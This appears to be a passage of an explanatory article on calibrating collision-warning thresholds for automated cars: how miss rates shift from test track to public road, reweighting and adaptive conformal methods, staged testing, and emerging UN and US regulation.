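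First, danger is much rarer on the road. Half of the encounters on a track may be dangerous, compared with one in a thousand situations on the road. For the filter in the earlier table of 10,000 situations, this difference reduces the share of alarms that are correct from 95% on such a track to less than 2% on the road. The difference doesn't affect the miss rate, because engineers calibrate on dangerous situations alone.

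The second change is in which dangers occur. Stationary obstacles are easy to stage, so they may dominate a track's near-misses. The figures in this table are invented:

| Danger | Share on the track | Share on the road | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle ahead | 90% | 18% | 2% |
| Somebody crossing the car's path | 10% | 82% | 32% |

The overall miss rate is 0.90 × 2% + 0.10 × 32% = 5% on the track and 0.18 × 2% + 0.82 × 32% = 26.6% on the road, even though the miss rate for each kind of danger is the same in both places.

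Third, the same speed and gap can lead to a different outcome on the road than on the track. The two drivers who noticed the van from 50 m had the same speed and gap, but only one crashed. If everyone on the track stops in time from 50 m, engineers may label that situation "safe" and leave it out of the calibration set. The threshold may then be too high to flag the same situation on the road, where drivers react later.

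### How far can the miss rate rise?

The correction for label noise also gives a simple bound that covers all three changes. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between the dangerous situations on the track and those on the road. The probability that a dangerous situation scores below the threshold can then differ by at most $d$:

$$\text{miss rate on the road} \le \text{miss rate on the track} + d$$

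With a miss rate of 5% on the track and $d$ = 0.10, the miss rate on the road is at most 15%.

The bound can be close to the actual miss rate. If 10% of the dangers on the road never occur on the track and the other 90% match the track exactly, $d$ is 0.10 and the bound is 15%. A score that misses every new danger then has a miss rate of 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%. The bound can also be much too high. In the table, if each kind of danger looks the same in both places, $d$ is 0.72 and the bound is 77%, but the actual miss rate is 26.6%.

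As with label noise, a stricter target can make up for a small distance. If $d$ is 0.02, a target miss rate of 3% on the track guarantees at most 5% on the road, and the average guarantee needs at least 33 near-misses instead of 19. If $d$ is 0.04, the target falls to 1% and the minimum rises to 99. Once $d$ reaches 0.05, this approach can't guarantee a 5% miss rate unless the system warns all the time.

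Estimating $d$ is harder. Engineers can train a classifier to tell track near-misses from road near-misses. If it correctly labels 80% of new cases from each group, $d$ is at least 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. But the classifier might tell the groups apart by the track's tarmac, which may have no effect on the risk score. Comparing the two sets of risk scores is better, because the threshold acts only on the score. The bound also holds with the distance between the scores in place of $d$, and that distance is never larger than $d$ and may be much smaller.

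Recent tests suggest that these distances are often large enough to matter. When Marques and colleagues (2026) used a single threshold in new simulated scenarios, its miss rate exceeded the 10% target by 12.5 percentage points with one model and 9.5 with the other. Chance aside, the distance between the old and new scenarios was therefore at least 0.125 as measured by the first model's score and 0.095 by the second's. Taylor and colleagues (2026) tried a clear-day threshold at night. If the limit was 20%, as in their other tests, the distance was at least 0.08 to 0.16.

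Neither test involved a move from track to road, which changes the layout, the weather and people's behaviour at once. Luo and colleagues' recordings from Boston and Singapore don't settle the question either, because the data was split at random, so both cities could appear in both the calibration set and the test set. Calibrating in one city and testing in the other would have been more informative.

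### Giving rare near-misses more weight

If engineers know how the mix of dangers differs, they can correct for it. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) weights each calibration case by how common such cases are in the new setting divided by how common they are in the calibration data. In the table, a stationary obstacle gets a weight of 18%/90% = 0.2, and somebody crossing gets 82%/10% = 8.2.

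For a new situation with weight $w_{\text{new}}$, the threshold has to satisfy

$$\frac{\text{total weight of near-misses below the threshold} + w_{\text{new}}}{\text{total weight of all near-misses} + w_{\text{new}}} \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the target miss rate. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary rule from before.

Suppose the track supplied 100 near-misses, 90 with a weight of 0.2 and 10 with a weight of 8.2. The weights add up to 18 + 82 = 100, but the ten heavy cases now decide almost everything. A common measure of how much information remains is the effective sample size:

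$$\frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{100^2}{90 \times 0.2^2 + 10 \times 8.2^2} = \frac{10{,}000}{676} \approx 15$$

Fifteen near-misses are too few for a 5% target, which needs at least 19 even when all the weights are equal. When somebody is crossing, the left-hand side of the exact rule is at least 8.2/108.2 = 7.6%, which exceeds the target even if no near-miss scores below the threshold. The system therefore has to warn every time somebody crosses, and a veto would forbid every manoeuvre.

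The same rule can be lax for stationary obstacles. As long as none of the ten crossing cases score below the threshold, it can be high enough that 24 of the 90 near-misses with stationary obstacles do. The system could then miss about a quarter of dangerous stationary obstacles and still meet the overall target, because it never misses anyone crossing. Separate thresholds would prevent this, but with only ten crossing cases, the lowest average miss rate that engineers could guarantee for them without constant warnings is 1/11, or 9.1%.

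On a track, it is better to stage the right mix from the start. With 18 stationary obstacles and 82 crossings, every weight would be 1 and all 100 near-misses would count fully. Engineers first need to know the mix on the road. If 16 of 20 near-misses on the road involve somebody crossing, the true share could be from about 56% to 94%, so the weight on each crossing could be from 5.6 to 9.4.

Reweighting can't account for a danger that never occurred on the track, because there are no cases to weight. It also assumes that the same measurements imply the same danger on the track and on the road. If drivers react later on the road, reweighting can't correct for that unless the data include how attentive they were.

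Waymo's recent failures show how hard it is to anticipate every danger. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its motorway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Engineers can stage both situations on a track, but they have to think of them first.

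### Adjusting the threshold on the road

Another approach is to keep changing the threshold as new cases come in. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this by updating a working target $\alpha_t$ after each case. Applied to dangerous situations, the rule is

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - m_t)$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the system missed the danger and 0 if it caught it, and $\gamma$ controls the size of the steps.

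With $\alpha$ = 5% and $\gamma$ = 0.02, each miss lowers the working target by 1.9 percentage points, and each catch raises it by 0.1. Three misses in a row lower it from 5% to −0.7%. The system then warns about everything until enough catches raise the working target above zero.

This limits the number of misses however the road changes. Adding up the steps shows that after $T$ dangerous situations, the share missed is at most

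$$5\% + \frac{0.05 + 0.019}{0.02\,T} = 5\% + \frac{3.45}{T}.$$

After 345 dangerous situations, the observed miss rate can't exceed 6%. Encountering that many would take about 900,000 miles at the 100-Car study's rate of one near-crash per 2,600 miles. A large fleet could drive this far fairly quickly, but the limit applies to the period as a whole, so most of the misses could still occur in a short stretch, such as the first week of snow.

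The rule also needs data on the dangers the system missed. If reviewers watch only the clips that set off an alarm, every danger they confirm counts as caught. After 50 such cases, the working target has risen from 5% to 10%, and the threshold has become more permissive without any evidence that this is safe. Reviewers therefore need another way to find missed dangers, such as a second detection method. If they take three weeks to label a clip, the threshold will be three weeks out of date.

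Serious crashes are much too rare to use for adjusting the threshold. Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) says Waymo reported no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in 67 million miles of driving in Los Angeles, where it would have expected human drivers to have 11 serious-injury crashes over the same distance. An adjustment based on such crashes would have had no data. Near-misses are more common, though a veto prevents some of them by blocking manoeuvres that would have revealed a mistake.

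The cars in a fleet also share weaknesses. Luo and colleagues found no strong correlation between failures in their two driving data sets, but if one faulty update reaches every car on the same day, many could miss the same danger before anyone labels the first case.

### From human near-misses to automated ones

A similar change affects a threshold calibrated on human near-misses and then applied to an automated car, even if both sets of data come from public roads. If there is no room to swerve, the surprised driver 50 m from the van can no longer avoid it, but an automated car that reacts after 0.5 s can still stop. Using the same threshold for both would make the automated car too cautious.

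In other situations, the threshold might not be cautious enough. A human driver may understand from a police officer's gesture that the road ahead is closed, while an automated car may take much longer to work this out or never do so. Logs of human driving contain few near-misses in such situations because people usually handle them well.

Automated cars also have their own pattern of crashes. The Los Angeles Times counted 186 reported Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County so far in 2026, and in 82 of them (44%) the Waymo was standing still. In one, it had moved over for an emergency vehicle, which then hit it. A score based only on what the car is about to hit would miss the danger in many of these cases. The score would also have to include a prediction of how other people will react when the car stops or pulls over.

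A threshold set for one automated car may also not hold for another. Waymo and Zoox use lidar, a laser-based sensor, but Tesla doesn't, so a score that uses lidar readings would need retraining and a new threshold for a Tesla. Even within one company, old near-misses become less relevant as the software improves. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's crash rate fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Some of this drop may reflect changes in where and how the cars drive, but a calibration set from 2023 would still poorly represent the dangers that remain.

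Human near-misses are useful for training because there are many more of them than near-misses involving the automated car. For calibration, engineers can start by recalculating which human near-misses would be dangerous given the automated car's reaction time and brakes. They should replace these cases with the car's own near-misses as soon as they have enough.

### Checking the threshold in stages

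The safest way to move from track to road is to find each problem at the stage where it does the least harm. A reasonable sequence would be:

1. **Replay.** Engineers freeze the threshold and run the score on recorded road driving, including near-misses it hasn't encountered before. This costs little and measures false alarms well, but the people in the recordings can't react to what the car does.
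2. **Simulation.** They vary the speed, weather and behaviour of other road users. Near-misses are plentiful here, and according to University of Michigan Engineering they outnumber crashes by a thousand to one in simulated testing.
3. **Track.** They repeat some of the simulated encounters with a real car, to check the sensors, the reaction delay and the brakes. If the scores differ clearly from those in the simulator, they correct the simulator before relying on it any further.
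4. **Silent running.** The system scores situations on public roads without controlling the car. Reviewers look for dangers it missed as well as checking its alarms.
5. **Limited use.** The veto takes effect in a small area, at low speeds and in good weather. Engineers recalibrate before each expansion, because the veto itself changes which situations the car gets into.

Guidance from the University of York supports keeping both physical stages. According to the guidance, engineers must validate a simulator before using its results to justify less road testing. Simulation can show that a system handles known problems, but it is less suited to showing resilience against unknown ones, so some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary.

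Silent running provides the most direct evidence about the threshold. As in calibration, 59 independent near-misses are enough to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, if they represent the dangers on the road and the system catches them all. At the 100-Car study's rate, collecting them takes about 153,000 miles. Even a system with a true miss rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of catching all 59. With 93 near-misses, engineers can allow one miss at the same level of confidence, and the same system's chance of passing rises to 76%. They have to choose the number of near-misses in advance, because a team that keeps testing until it gets a good result will eventually approve a bad threshold.

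Silent running can't show how other drivers respond to a veto, since the car never carries one out. If the system would have braked for a plastic bag, the log records a false alarm but not the effect on the car behind, which would have had to brake too. Evidence of those effects has to come from limited use with the veto active.

### What regulators ask for

Regulators are starting to require evidence from several of these stages, but the new international rules don't set a maximum miss rate. In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The forum approved two texts because countries belong to different agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26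 also covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026, and they have six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect when that period ends, around the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

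Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global regulation, explains that manufacturers must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The evidence comes from simulation, track tests and real-world tests. Manufacturers must also monitor their vehicles in use and report safety problems. The draft sets qualitative requirements for driving, such as that the system's behaviour "shall not cause a collision", without numerical limits. A manufacturer could include a calibrated threshold in its safety case, but would have to explain why the target is strict enough and why a result from the track applies to the road.

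Regulation No. 185 specifically addresses coverage, or how fully the tests represent the conditions in which the car will drive. According to Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, manufacturers need a method, metrics and targets for coverage, and assessors consider the combined coverage of virtual, track and real-world tests. The tests must also include conditions at and beyond the limits of where the system is meant to operate. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in stressing these rules, but it quotes the relevant paragraphs.

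Testing more kinds of danger helps with those the track would otherwise leave out, but it doesn't ensure that they occur in the same proportions as on the road. The 100 track near-misses in the earlier example included both kinds of danger, and the miss rate still rose from 5% to 26.6%. A good safety case would therefore report how often each danger occurs on the road as well as whether the tests included it.

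A proposed amendment to the global regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document what each simulator can be used for and its limits. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that proposed guidance for Regulation No. 185 would let assessors run their own confirmatory tests in simulation, including tests outside the system's intended conditions. The European Union already has rules with criteria for judging manufacturers' test results, especially those from simulation, and for the data manufacturers must report once vehicles are in use.

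The United States has no equivalent national requirement yet. According to Sidley, the global regulation doesn't automatically change US law, and the country almost certainly won't adopt it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is planning its own rules. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg in July 2026 that the agency would first seek comments on which "behavioral competencies" automated vehicles need and how to test them, as Claims Journal reports. Officials hope to finish before President Trump's current term ends. NHTSA is also funding a three-year, $5 million consortium to collect data for performance standards, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026).

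One recent decision resembles the last stage of the sequence above. According to Hunton, NHTSA exempted Zoox's robotaxi from parts of eight vehicle standards on condition that the agency can issue operational authorisations, which may expand as the technology matures. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the agency withdrew in June its proposal for a broader voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles.

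Morrison wants objective standards that let a manufacturer "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. That is fair to manufacturers, but a fixed test is predictable, like a track where every driver expects the obstacle. Once companies know the scenarios, they can tune their systems to pass them, and the results become a weaker guide to how the systems behave in other situations. Regulators could reduce this problem by keeping some scenarios secret and by comparing test results with near-misses on the road.
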